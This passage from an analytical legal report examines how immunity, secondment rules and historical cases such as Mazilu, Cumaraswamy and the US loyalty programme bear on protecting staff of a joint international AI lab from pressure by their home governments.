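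The General Assembly allowed him to make temporary exceptions for such cases, initially for up to three years from January 2014. This kept the officers in their posts, but it meant adjusting UN rules to fit national laws. An exception for a pension contribution does little harm, but one that let a researcher obey a national intelligence law would defeat the purpose of the oath. Nothing in the arrangement for soldiers and police suggests that the Assembly would accept such an exception.

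Pay was also an easier problem than military command. In most countries a serving officer remains subject to military discipline, and disobeying an order can be a crime. An AI lab that borrowed specialists from a defence ministry or a military cyber unit would have to ask whether the home state had suspended its power of command during the secondment. A promise to hold the officer's post open would not mean that it had.

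### National experts at the European Commission and police at Interpol

The European Commission's national experts remain in their home employer's service throughout their secondment, so the Commission depends on rules of conduct to keep them independent. Its 2008 decision requires them to act solely in the Commission's interests and not to seek or take instructions from any outside government, organization or person. They assist the Commission's permanent staff and may not hold management posts, which limits the damage if an expert does not act independently. Hammarskjöld similarly wanted to keep secondees away from assignments where their nationality could cause embarrassment.

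The lending employer and the expert must both undertake to tell the Commission about any change during the secondment that could create a conflict of interest. An approach from a security service could reasonably count as such a change. But if the employer is a ministry that wants the service to succeed, it has little reason to report the approach, and the expert may be afraid to report it alone. The employer can also end the secondment by giving notice, so the expert can lose the post well before the planned term ends.

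Interpol relies on secondment more than most organizations do. National police forces lend it many of the officers at its General Secretariat and usually keep paying them. Its constitution contains both halves of the non-instruction rule, but a seconded officer is there partly because of contacts with the force at home and has to exchange information with it as part of the job. Interpol can't ask these officers to stop talking to their own police, so it needs clear rules on which information they may pass on and through which channel.

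A joint AI lab would be in a similar position if it wanted its secondees to take knowledge back to national institutes. The more routine contact it allowed, the more easily an officer from a secondee's home state could present a request for unpublished results as part of the normal exchange.

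## Does immunity protect staff from their own government?

In law, international staff can generally claim functional immunity for their official acts against any state that has accepted it, including their own. Refusing to hand over a lab's property would very probably count as an official act. But a government that ignores immunity can detain a person for months or years before anyone enforces it. Immunity also doesn't protect a secondee from much of what they have to fear, such as a lost career or pressure on relatives.

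### What the 1946 Convention covers

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) sets out the immunity of UN staff. The official register lists 162 parties, including China and the United States (United Nations, *Convention sur les privilèges et immunités des Nations Unies*). The Convention protects three groups of people differently.

| Group | Immunity from legal process | Immunity from arrest | Does it apply against the person's own state? |
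|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates of member states | For acts as a delegate | Yes | No, section 15 rules this out |
| UN officials | For words and acts in their official capacity | Not mentioned, except for the most senior | Yes, nothing rules it out |
| Experts on mission | For words and acts in the course of the mission | Yes | Yes, nothing rules it out |

A secondee with a UN letter of appointment is an official. A person on loan has no such letter and would more likely count as an expert on mission, who has clearer protection from arrest than an official does, which seems backwards. Officials can still argue that their immunity from legal process covers arrest, so nobody may detain them over an official act, but the text leaves a government some room to disagree.

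Immunity belongs to the organization. At the UN, the Secretary-General may waive it, and has a duty to do so if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The staff member can't waive it, so a security officer gains nothing by making a researcher sign it away. But the researcher can't insist on it either if the organization would rather avoid a quarrel with the government.

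Section 18 also exempts officials from "national service obligations", which most naturally means conscription. A Chinese official might argue that the phrase also covers a duty to help the intelligence services. Nobody seems to have tested this argument, and a court could easily answer that an occasional request for help isn't service.

Under section 34, a state that joins the Convention is supposed to be able to carry it out under its own law. China therefore could not cite its National Intelligence Law in answer to a UN complaint, although a Chinese court might still apply that law to a staff member who appeared before it.

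### Are model weights archives?

The Convention protects the UN's property and documents as well as its people. Under section 3, UN property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Section 4 makes the UN's archives inviolable, along with "all documents belonging to it or held by it", so authorities may not search, seize or read them without the UN's consent.

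A lab's notebooks, training logs, emails and personnel files are plainly documents. Model weights are harder to classify because the Convention defines neither "archives" nor "documents", and its drafters were thinking of paper. No court appears to have ruled on how to classify weights.

The 1963 treaty on consular relations counts films, tapes and codes as consular archives, which suggests that the medium matters little. Weights are also a kind of record, since they store the result of a training run. But people run weights rather than read them, so a government could argue that they are closer to a machine than to a document. Weights would then have only the protection that section 3 gives to property, which is weaker against copying because the lab's own file stays where it was and the government could deny that it had interfered with anything. A file on the organization's servers is probably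 a document whatever it encodes, but a lab would be unwise to rely on this without stating it in its founding agreement.

Archives can also lose their protection. In December 1987, in litigation over the collapse of the International Tin Council, Britain's House of Lords held that documents the council had passed to its members or to outsiders no longer belonged to its archives. If a lab gave each national institute a copy of its weights, the institutes' governments could probably obtain those copies. A laptop owned by a secondee's home institute raises a similar problem, since the lab could claim its files on the laptop but not the laptop itself.

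The organization's archives should keep their legal protection even if an American cloud company stores them, because the protection applies "wherever located". In practice, the company might receive a secret order and hand over the files without raising the organization's immunity, and the organization might never learn of it. The rule on archives also does not cover what a researcher remembers, so it offers little protection against a request to describe the lab's progress or its staff.

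### Mazilu and the refused travel permit

The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) is the leading authority on immunity against a person's own state. It concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom his government had nominated to a UN sub-commission on discrimination and minorities. In August 1985 the sub-commission asked him to write a report on human rights and young people.

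Mazilu was due to present his report in Geneva in August 1987 but did not appear. Romania told the UN that he had suffered a heart attack. Mazilu later wrote that he had been in hospital twice and had been forced to retire from his government posts, and that he was willing to travel but the authorities refused him a permit. By his account, a foreign ministry commission asked him in February 1988 to decline "voluntarily" to submit the report, and he refused. He complained repeatedly of strong pressure on himself and his family.

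The UN tried to reach him, but its telegrams did not arrive and its information centre in Bucharest could not find him. Romania said that any UN investigation in the country would interfere in its internal affairs. In May 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Court whether the Convention's section on experts applied to him.

According to the International Court of Justice, Romania's three main arguments were that rapporteurs work only occasionally and so are not experts on mission, that an expert's immunity begins only with a journey for the mission, and that in the expert's own country it covers only activities actually connected with the mission. The Court unanimously held that the section applied. It reasoned that whether someone is an expert depends on the nature of the task, and that a person can carry out a mission without leaving home.

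On nationality, the Court noted that the Convention's article on delegates expressly removes their immunity against their own state, while the articles on officials and experts have no such rule. It explained that officials and experts have immunity to secure their independence, which "must be respected by all States including the State of nationality". It added that some states had entered reservations about their own nationals, which would hardly have been necessary if the Convention gave those nationals no protection.

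The ruling itself covers only experts on mission, but this part of its reasoning also mentions officials. It would be odd if a secondee on the staff had less independence to protect than an unpaid rapporteur.

The opinion did not bind Romania, which had not accepted the clause that makes the Court's opinions decisive in disputes over the Convention. The Council therefore asked only for ordinary advice, and it did not ask whether Romania had violated Mazilu's immunity. Judge Oda thought the Court should have paid more attention to the facts, above all that the government had cut Mazilu off from the UN office helping him with the report.

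Mazilu sent his report to Geneva "through various channels", and the UN circulated it in July 1989, before the Court ruled. Romania replied that since his illness he had lacked the intellectual capacity to write such a report. The Court's opinion of 15 December established his rights, but on the night of 21 December the security police took him, his wife and his son to prison. They were freed the next day because the revolution had brought down the government.

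### Cumaraswamy and the Secretary-General's finding

Ten years later a second case settled who decides whether an act is official. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 a trade magazine, *International Commercial Litigation*, quoted him on the Malaysian courts. Two companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia, seeking 30 million ringgit (about $12 million) each, and three more lawsuits followed in 1997.

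The UN's lawyers examined the interview and concluded that Cumaraswamy had spoken as rapporteur. The Secretary-General then issued a note saying that he was immune. Malaysia's foreign minister filed a certificate with the trial court that did not mention the note, and refused repeated UN requests to amend it. The judge treated the note as merely an opinion and ordered Cumaraswamy to file a defence and pay costs. Malaysia's highest court refused him leave to appeal, calling him "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

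The Court's opinion, the International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), went almost entirely his way. By fourteen votes to one it held that he was immune for what he had said in the interview. It also set out how a state must handle such a claim:

- The Secretary-General assesses whether the person acted within their functions, and national courts may set that finding aside only for "the most compelling reasons".
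- The government must pass the finding on to its courts.
- The courts must decide on immunity at the outset, before they hear the rest of the case.
- The person must not bear any costs that the courts impose.

Judge Koroma dissented. He thought the Court should have examined the facts itself instead of relying on another UN organ's finding, and that the Convention lets each state choose how to achieve the required result. The objection has some force, since the Secretary-General is hardly neutral about the UN's own people. But a researcher would be worse off if the home state's courts could decide afresh what counted as the lab's business, because they could take a very narrow view of it.

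The lawsuits continued after the opinion. Malaysia had no reservation and accepted the opinion as decisive, and its attorney-general and foreign minister passed it to the courts. But a High Court registrar refused to strike out one of the claims, ruling that the opinion did not bind his court, according to Malaysiakini's *Param's UN immunity appeal judgment postponed*. On 7 July 2000, in *Insas Bhd and Another v. Dato’ Param Cumaraswamy* (2000), a High Court judge held that it did bind Malaysian courts and struck out a claim for 60 million ringgit. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur* reported that three claims were still pending. The plaintiffs withdrew those in 2001, more than five years after the interview, according to Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn*.

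Cumaraswamy's opponents were private companies, and he was never in prison, but his case is still useful to a researcher at a joint AI lab. If the rule from his case applied to the lab, its director could certify that a refusal was an official act, and the home state's courts would have to start from that finding.

### Which states limit immunity for their own nationals?

A state can limit how the Convention applies to it by entering a reservation when it joins. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists 24 states with reservations or declarations in its entry *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations*. Most of these concern taxes, land or the role of the International Court of Justice.

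| State | Limit that affects its own nationals | Immunity for official acts |
|---|---|---|
| China | None, but it has a reservation on section 30, which sends disputes to the Court | Kept |
| United States | No exemption from tax or national service, for citizens and permanent residents | Kept |
| Armenia, Laos, Nepal, South Korea, Thailand | No exemption from national service | Kept |
| Mexico | Only the listed protections when they work in Mexico | Kept |
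| Venezuela | Officials and experts are treated like delegates | Removed as against Venezuela |

Venezuela's 1998 reservation is the only one on the list that plainly removes the protection Mazilu won against his own government. Under it, a Venezuelan at the UN would have no immunity against Venezuela for anything, including refusing to spy.

China entered a reservation to section 30 without elaborating, and its effect is much like Romania's. A Chinese UN official is entitled to immunity in China, but if China disputed this, the UN could probably obtain only an advisory opinion that China had not agreed to treat as decisive. Britain objected to the reservation in 1979, as it has to most similar reservations. China's 1986 regulations on diplomatic immunity leave the treatment of UN officials to the conventions it has joined, so they don't appear to reduce Chinese nationals' protection any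 further.

The United States raised its points about tax and national service in 1946 but did not join the convention until 1970. Its instrument of accession (United Nations, 1970) also preserves its power to deport foreigners who abuse their residence through activities outside their official capacity. Before 1970, American courts relied on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which is still in force. The act protects the official acts of employees, including Americans, but only at organizations the President has designated, which are generally ones in which the United States participates. The President can also limit or withdraw the protection.

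None of EFAI's seven founding states has a reservation to the 1946 convention. That would help EFAI's staff only if the lab had a comparable convention of its own, because the 1946 convention covers only the UN and the EDIC form provides no immunity.

### When is refusing, or spying, an official act?

Suppose the home state charges a researcher with obstruction for refusing to copy the weights. The researcher had access to them only through the lab, whose rules forbid staff to pass on unpublished information. Protecting the weights is part of the job, so the refusal looks like an act in an official capacity. A prosecutor might reply that the offence was a citizen's failure to help the state and had nothing to do with the lab. That argument is weak when the state demands the lab's own property, but stronger when an officer asks about a colleague's debts or political views, which the researcher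 may know about only through social contact.

The same test works against a researcher who agrees to spy. American courts applied it to three sets of Soviet citizens on the UN staff:

- Valentin Gubitchev, an engineer working on the UN's new headquarters, was with Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, when the FBI arrested them both in March 1949. He had entered the country on a Soviet diplomatic passport and claimed diplomatic immunity. The court held that he was a UN employee and that espionage was no part of his job there. It gave him a 15-year sentence in 1950 but suspended it on condition that he left the country.
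- Igor Melekh, who headed a Russian language section in the Secretariat, faced charges in 1960 of conspiring to obtain defence information. The courts in New York and Chicago rejected his claims of immunity. The government dropped the case in 1961, again on condition that he left.
- Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev bought secrets about submarine warfare from an American naval officer who was working with the FBI. A New Jersey court refused them immunity in 1978, and each received 50 years in prison. In April 1979 the United States exchanged them for five Soviet prisoners.

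These were prosecutions by the host state, so they aren't direct evidence about protection from a home state. They do show that an order from home doesn't turn spying into official work. Whether an act is official depends on the person's function in the organization, and stealing from a lab isn't part of anyone's job there.

The rule also gives a hostile home state an obvious way around immunity. It can accuse a researcher of passing its secrets to foreigners rather than of refusing to spy. No court would treat passing secrets as an official act, and the state can hold the trial in private so that nobody can check the accusation.

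### Three arrests by a home state

Something like this may have happened to Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish employee of the UN. In August 1979 she stopped in Warsaw on her way to a new UN post in Mongolia, and the Polish authorities arrested her. The UN asked to see her because it needed to know what the charges were based on to judge whether they concerned her work. Poland refused. In March 1980 a military court sentenced her to seven years for spying for a NATO country. The UN's appeals did not secure her release on grounds of immunity, and she remained in prison until 1984. The secrecy around the case left the UN with little information and makes it impossible to say whether the charge was true.

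Aydın Sefa Akay had much stronger protection. He was a Turkish judge on the UN court that handles the remaining cases from the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals, and its statute gives judges diplomatic immunity while they are working for it. Turkey arrested him in September 2016, two months after a failed coup, and accused him of belonging to the movement it blamed for the coup. At the time, he was working from home on a Rwandan case. The UN asserted his immunity and asked for his release. In January 2017 the court's president, Theodor Meron, ordered Turkey to free him and stop the proceedings. Turkey did neither, and Meron reported it to the Security Council.

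In June 2017 a Turkish court convicted Akay of membership of a terrorist organization, sentenced him to seven and a half years and released him pending appeal, after almost nine months in detention. The Secretary-General did not reappoint him when his term ended in 2018. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated his rights by detaining him and searching his home despite his immunity. The UN did nearly everything that Cumaraswamy's case would suggest, but no court enforced the immunity against Turkey until more than seven years after Akay's arrest. A Chinese or American researcher could not bring a case against their own government in that court.

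Meng Hongwei's case is the least like a secondee's. He was president of Interpol, an elected and largely part-time post, and remained a vice-minister of public security in China. He disappeared in September 2018 after flying from France to China. Interpol asked the Chinese authorities about him, and on 7 October it announced that it had received his resignation with immediate effect. It accepted the resignation and elected a successor the following month. It does not appear to have publicly claimed immunity for him.

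In January 2020, a Chinese court sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes. The charges concerned his posts in China, so immunity for Interpol business would not have covered them even if Interpol had claimed it. There is no public evidence that he had refused an order about Interpol. His wife, who obtained asylum in France, accused Interpol of failing to protect him. The case is mainly a warning about Interpol's reaction, because it accepted his resignation when nobody outside China could reach him to ask whether he meant it.

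All three were in their own countries when the authorities detained them. A researcher working abroad most needs immunity on visits home, where the organization can do least to enforce it.

### What immunity does not reach

Immunity protects people from legal process, and most forms of pressure don't involve any. For example, a home institute can pass over a returning researcher for promotion without taking legal action. Romania forced Mazilu out of his government posts, and the Court's opinion did not address whether it was legally allowed to.

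Pensions were a known problem from the start. According to a United Nations report, when the UN's founders approved the Convention in 1946, a separate resolution dealt with the accrued pension rights of officials whom governments transferred or seconded. The Convention does not mention those rights.

Immunity covers passports only partly. The UN can issue its officials a laissez-passer, a travel document that the Convention obliges member states to accept. It does not replace a nationality, and an officer at Beijing airport can still enforce an exit ban against its holder. In Mazilu's case, Judge Shahabuddeen wrote that an expert could invoke immunity to begin an official journey. That would at least give an argument to a researcher whom the home state stopped on the way back to the lab, but not to one who only wanted a passport renewed.

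Relatives have even less protection. The Convention gives officials' spouses and dependants some help with immigration rules and with getting home in an international crisis, but it does not protect them from pressure by the home state. Judge Evensen argued in a separate opinion that an expert's protection must extend to the family "to a reasonable extent", because respect for family life is part of what makes independence possible. The Court did not adopt this view, and even under it, a researcher's parents or adult siblings might not be covered.

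When the secondment ends, immunity continues for what the researcher did in the job. The Convention expressly provides for this for experts, and lawyers generally accept it for officials. A former secondee should therefore be safe from prosecution for refusing a demand while at the lab. But if an officer asks for the same information a year later, immunity does not cover a new refusal, because the researcher is now a private citizen.

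## What has happened when governments pressed their own nationals?

Governments have pressed their own citizens in international organizations through loyalty checks, control over careers, secret recruitment and sanctions. The fullest public record concerns the United States, which investigated Americans on the staff of the UN and its agencies in the 1950s. Many of those who refused to cooperate lost their jobs. Tribunals later ruled for some of them, but in practice they received compensation and did not get their jobs back.

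### The Senate hearings of 1952

When the UN was new, its first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, asked the US government to help him find qualified Americans. It declined because it did not want to appear to influence his choice of staff. Liberia's delegate quoted Lie's account of this at the UN General Assembly's *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953). From 1949, however, the US government gave Lie information about its nationals.

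In 1952, amid the Korean War and American fear of communist infiltration, a federal grand jury in New York and the Senate's internal security subcommittee both questioned Americans on the UN staff. Some refused to say whether they were or had been communists, citing the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects witnesses from having to incriminate themselves.

Lie ended the temporary contracts of staff who had refused to answer, and asked three lawyers from the United States, Britain and Belgium what to do about the permanent staff. According to a New York Times analysis quoted in *U.N. Judgment Day*, they advised that the United States, as host, could insist that anyone it considered disloyal be removed from the UN's staff in the country. They also advised the UN to dismiss employees who refused to answer because they might incriminate themselves. In December Lie dismissed the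 permanent staff who still refused. Prosecutors charged none of the dismissed staff with espionage.

Lie could say that he was acting on a fact, the refusal to testify, rather than on a government's suspicion. But the lawyers' advice also covered people who were "likely" to be subversive, and the evidence for that would come mostly from the government that wanted them gone. An annex to Lie's own report warned that the UN could not survive if its administrative decisions rested on "mere suspicion".

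Delegates disagreed on how far a government could go. Liberia's delegate said that each state must be the sole judge of threats to its own security, but he also asked whether such investigations endangered the UN's international character. Britain's delegate wanted a balance between staff independence and the security of member states, particularly host states.

### How the loyalty programme worked

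On 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office, President Truman made the checks permanent. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) gives the procedure in its amended form:

1. The UN sends the State Department the name of each American whom it employs or is considering.
2. Officials search the files of the FBI, the federal personnel office and other agencies. For some appointments of up to six months, they search only the State Department's files.
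3. If they find "derogatory information", the FBI carries out a full investigation.
4. A Loyalty Board, which President Eisenhower added in June 1953, offers the person a hearing. It then decides whether there is "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government.
5. The State Department sends the board's opinion to the head of the organization as advice.

Other organizations to which the United States belonged could join the programme by agreement. The programme was easiest for employees whom the federal government had lent, by detail or transfer, because they did not need another check of agency files if they had already passed one and nothing new had come up.

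The order recognized the Secretary-General's independence, and the board could only advise, but in practice its advice carried great weight. An official told Congress in 1963 that the UN did not put Americans on its payroll until the investigation was complete. The official said that only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds by then, but that in many cases organizations had decided not to hire someone. The programme therefore mostly affected applicants, who seldom learned why they had been turned down and had no employment contract to enforce.

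In 1945 the commission preparing the UN considered requiring the consent of a candidate's government for each appointment. Hammarskjöld recalled that the great majority of states voted this down because it would let governments put indirect political pressure on the Secretary-General. The later clearance requirement for Americans was very similar to the rejected proposal.

### The awards that the General Assembly had to pay

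Twenty-one of the dismissed Americans appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, and eleven won, according to Time's *United Nations*. The tribunal held that using a constitutional right to stay silent was not the kind of serious misconduct that justified summary dismissal. Time reported in 1953 that it awarded seven of them damages of $6,000 to $40,000. One was an anthropologist specializing in Africa, a field the tribunal considered very narrow.

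The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate the other four. Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie in April 1953, declined, and the tribunal awarded them compensation instead. The eleven awards came to $179,420.

The United States asked the General Assembly not to pay. According to *Dismissals by UN*, a newspaper report of July 1954, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in December 1953 whether it had a right to refuse. The United States and Greece argued before the court that it did, while France, Britain and the Netherlands argued that it did not.

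In *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to three that the General Assembly had no right to refuse, on any ground, to pay the tribunal's awards. According to the summary of the opinion, the tribunal's judgements were "final and without appeal" under its statute, so the Assembly had created a real court, not an advisory committee. The Court also reasoned that the Secretary-General signs employment contracts on behalf of the whole UN, so the UN was the losing party and the Assembly, as one of its organs, had to honour the result. The Assembly's control of the budget did not change this, because it must pay debts that the organization already owes.

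The Court added that the Assembly could create a procedure for reviewing the tribunal's judgements but was poorly suited to judge such cases itself, particularly as the UN was a party to them. The Assembly paid the awards from a special fund and in 1955 set up a review committee, which Yakimetz used three decades later.

The opinion matters for any body whose members control its money. The United States was the UN's largest contributor, yet it could not use the budget to undo a ruling in favour of its own citizens. But the opinion did not protect their jobs, only the award, so a government that mainly wanted them out of the UN had still succeeded.

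### Duberg and the loyalty questionnaire

The International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation upon Complaints* (1956) describes how the US government tried to question Peter Duberg, an American employee of UNESCO, about his loyalty. Duberg had joined UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, in June 1949, and his renewed fixed-term contract ran to the end of 1954. In February 1953 the US representative to UNESCO sent him a loyalty questionnaire, and a year later the Loyalty Board sent another. He answered neither, and the board then invited him to a hearing at the American embassy in Paris. In July 1954 he told UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, that his conscience did not allow him to attend.

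A week earlier Evans had told all professional staff with expiring contracts that they would get another year if UNESCO needed them and they met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. Nobody had questioned Duberg's efficiency or competence, but in August Evans wrote to him that his refusal was not consistent with the "high standards of integrity" UNESCO required, and that he would get no new contract. A majority of UNESCO's internal appeals board thought Evans should reverse the decision, but he would not.

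Evans, himself an American, removed seven Americans who had refused to submit to the investigation, according to Boel's *An American Paradox* (2019). He kept an eighth, Julian Behrstock, despite a request from the US authorities to dismiss him. Behrstock had agreed to testify, but only about himself.

Behrstock's compromise is probably the closest precedent for a researcher whom an officer asks to report on colleagues. Behrstock protected the people around him and kept his post. But his compromise would be a poor general rule, because the difference between him and Duberg was that he had given their government some of what it wanted.

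Duberg took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal. In *Duberg v. UNESCO* (1955), the tribunal rejected Evans's central argument, listed in the case's published headings as a "Duty to Dispel Suspicion". It held that an official's refusal to help a national inquiry into loyalty did not show a lack of integrity towards UNESCO. It also held that the Director-General must not help one member state carry out its domestic policy, because he would then have to do the same for all of them and no official could feel secure. Two colleagues, David Leff and a Mrs Wilcox, won on the same day in April 1955, and a Mrs Bernstein won that October. In Britain, an MP asked the education minister to have his representative at UNESCO request Evans's resignation, and the minister refused (Hansard, 1955).

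UNESCO's Executive Board then challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction. Under the tribunal's statute, only the board, not the staff, could ask the International Court of Justice to review a judgement. The Court's answer would bind UNESCO. The Court held no oral hearing and received the staff's arguments in writing through UNESCO.

In October 1956 the Court upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction by ten votes to three and left the four judgements in force. UNESCO had argued that a fixed-term contract ends on its own, leaving nothing to dispute. The Court accepted that Duberg had no right to a renewal, but found that in practice organizations had often treated fixed-term staff as entitled to be considered for one. Evans's own memorandum, which offered renewals to everyone who qualified, strengthened the claim.

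The board had also asked whether the tribunal could rule on the attitude a Director-General should take towards a member state. The Court said this question did not call for an answer. The statement that an organization's head must not carry out one government's policy therefore rests on the tribunal's authority, and the Court neither endorsed nor rejected it.

The four won compensation, but as Boel notes, UNESCO did not reinstate them. A researcher at a joint AI lab would very likely have a fixed-term contract too. The precedent is encouraging if the lab has accepted such a tribunal's jurisdiction and published its criteria for renewing contracts. Without a document like Evans's memorandum, a researcher would find it much harder to prove that they lost the post because they refused a government's demand.

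### How American courts stopped the programme

The programme ran for another three decades before Americans defeated it in US courts. David Ozonoff, a doctor, had been cleared in 1970, after a full FBI investigation, to write a monograph for the World Health Organization (WHO). When he applied again, he did not want another investigation, but WHO would not process his application without one.

In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled for Ozonoff under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The loyalty order allowed investigators to count "advocacy" of revolution as a sign of disloyalty, but American law lets the government punish such advocacy only when it is likely to produce lawless action very soon. The court limited its ruling to people applying to WHO.

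William Hinton's case ended the US clearance checks on Americans hired by international organizations. Hinton was an agricultural specialist from Pennsylvania who had written several books on China. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hired him for a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia in 1980, 1981 and 1982, and he passed a check each time. In 1983 his clearance stalled for about twenty months, and the organization told him it could not complete his appointment without the clearance report. He returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government.

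In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that no part of the order was enforceable as written. The order did not define "loyalty" or "derogatory information", so investigators could decide for themselves what counted. The Loyalty Board could also send damaging information to the employer before the person had a hearing, and the judge said this made the hearing "a sham".

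The government's lawyers in the case described all American employees of international organizations as "de facto" representatives of the United States. They also argued that an organization might put an American on a team meant to balance its members' interests, and would be misled if that American did not represent American interests. This is almost the opposite of Article 100, under which international staff represent no government. The judge objected on a different ground, that the government was punishing speech if it screened people for their political views.

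The court also barred the government from telling anyone else, including international organizations, whether it considered Hinton or any other American loyal, according to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, a note on the judgement.

The programme still exists on paper. The Office of the Federal Register lists amendments to the order up to 1978 but no revocation, and the eCFR's *Title 5 Administrative Personnel* still had a chapter for the Loyalty Board in June 2026. There seems to be no public record of the board screening anyone since the injunction. The injunction may be open to challenge, because in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally may not issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. A government that wanted to revive the checks could ask a court to limit the 1986 injunction to Hinton,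 who died in 2004, but it would still have to draft a standard that satisfied the First Amendment.

### Soviet staff at the UN

The Soviet Union had less need to investigate its nationals on the UN staff because it had chosen them itself. Lie told the General Assembly in 1953 that he had never managed to apply his normal recruitment procedures to Soviet staff, and he called this a violation of the secretariat's international character.

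The Soviet government nominated its own candidates, nearly always on fixed-term secondment, and brought them home after a few years. Anyone who displeased the Soviet mission could expect no extension and perhaps no further foreign posting. The mission also controlled much of their daily life in New York, where many lived in a compound it ran in the Bronx.

Soviet staff also had to hand over part of their UN salaries. Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN until he defected in 1978, described the practice in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985). Staff kept roughly what a Soviet diplomat of the same rank earned, and the rest went to the state. The arrangement brought in hard currency for the government, but it also made it harder for staff to act independently, because they had little chance to build up savings to fall back on if they quarrelled with their government.

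In May 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a report on Soviet staff in the UN Secretariat. People outside American intelligence can check some of its claims more fully than others.

| Claim | Evidence apart from US intelligence |
|---|---|
| Nearly all Soviet staff served on short secondments | UN personnel records and court documents, including those in Yakimetz's case |
| They handed over part of their pay | Accounts by defectors, Shevchenko among them |
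| Some of them spied | The American convictions of Enger and Chernyayev in 1978 |
| About a quarter of the Soviet staff in the New York secretariat were intelligence officers | None that is public |
| All the others had to help the KGB when it asked | Partial support from defectors |

The estimate of a quarter therefore rests on US intelligence alone, and the committee did not publish the evidence for it. The estimate may well have been right, but the US government was in a dispute with Moscow over the size of the Soviet presence in New York and had a reason to publicize a high figure. Shevchenko is not a fully independent witness either, because he had secretly worked for the CIA before he defected.

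Congress responded in 1985 by ordering the government to withhold part of the American contribution to the UN, equal to the US share of the salaries that staff were passing to their governments. This put pressure on the UN, which could not stop the practice by itself, but did not help a Soviet official who wanted to keep the money.

### Wu Hongbo's loyalty

Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, was the UN's Under-Secretary-General for economic and social affairs from 2012 to 2017. In December 2018 he said on Chinese state television that a Chinese national serving as an international official must not be careless about China's interests, and that he would firmly defend them where its sovereignty and security were at stake. As an example, he described how he had UN security remove Dolkun Isa, a leader of the Uyghur exile movement, from a UN forum on indigenous peoples in April 2017. Isa was an accredited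 participant.

No public evidence shows that Beijing ordered Wu to do this, and he presented it as something to be proud of, so a breach of the ban on receiving instructions would be hard to prove. But the UN oath is broader. It requires officials to act with only the organization's interests in view, which by his own account Wu did not do.

Wu had already left the UN when he made the remarks, and there is no sign that the UN took any action. China appointed him its special representative for European affairs in 2019. The appointment may have had nothing to do with the incident, but a junior Chinese official watching the programme would have seen little risk in following his example. A joint lab would face the same difficulty with a researcher who is happy to help the home state, because rules that make it safe to refuse only help people who want to refuse.

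### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Bob Pickard, a Canadian who was head of communications at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in Beijing, resigned in June 2023 and left China at once. He said publicly that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank, and compared their role to that of an internal secret police. He alleged that Chinese colleagues answered to a Party organization inside an institution that should have been independent of it. He did not say that his own government had pressed him.

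The bank called the allegations baseless, and in July 2023 it said an internal review had found no evidence of undue influence by the Party on its decisions. Neither side's evidence is very strong. Pickard published no documents proving that the Party had directed a particular decision. The bank investigated itself, and Chinese employees in Beijing would have taken a considerable risk by confirming his claims.

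The Canadian government suspended its activity at the bank on the day Pickard resigned. In December 2023 it extended the suspension indefinitely and said it would study the bank's governance with other members. Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice-minister of finance, became the bank's president in January 2026.

The dispute shows how hard it is to settle such a claim afterwards. Party membership is legal and common among senior Chinese professionals, and it does not in itself prove that someone is taking outside instructions. To avoid the same argument, a lab would need to decide in advance whether staff may hold political party meetings at work and whether they must disclose any post they hold in a party.

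### Hungarian recruiters in Brussels

In October 2025 the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36 and partners including Der Spiegel and the Belgian newspaper De Tijd reported that Hungary's foreign intelligence service had tried between 2012 and 2018 to recruit Hungarians in the EU institutions. According to the reports, officers under diplomatic cover at Hungary's mission to the EU approached officials at the European Commission, among others. They appealed to patriotism and offered money or career help in exchange for inside information and influence over documents.

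The approaches started as ordinary conversations between compatriots. A diplomat may properly ask a Commission official how a file is progressing, and it can take several meetings before the official realizes that the diplomat is an intelligence officer. One official told the reporters that they had turned down a request for a more formal arrangement, but others may have accepted. The network reportedly collapsed around 2017 because the officers' carelessness attracted attention.

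Hungary's government dismissed the reports as a smear. The Commission said it would set up an internal group to examine them. Olivér Várhelyi, who had led the Hungarian mission for part of the period and is now a European commissioner, told the Commission's president that he had not known of any attempt to recruit Commission staff.

These findings come from journalists, not a court, and rest partly on unnamed sources, but they are some of the best public evidence of how an intelligence service approaches its country's nationals on an international staff. The reports describe persuasion and inducements, but no order under a law compelling assistance. As an EU member, Hungary is also obliged by treaty to respect the independence of Commission staff.

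### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

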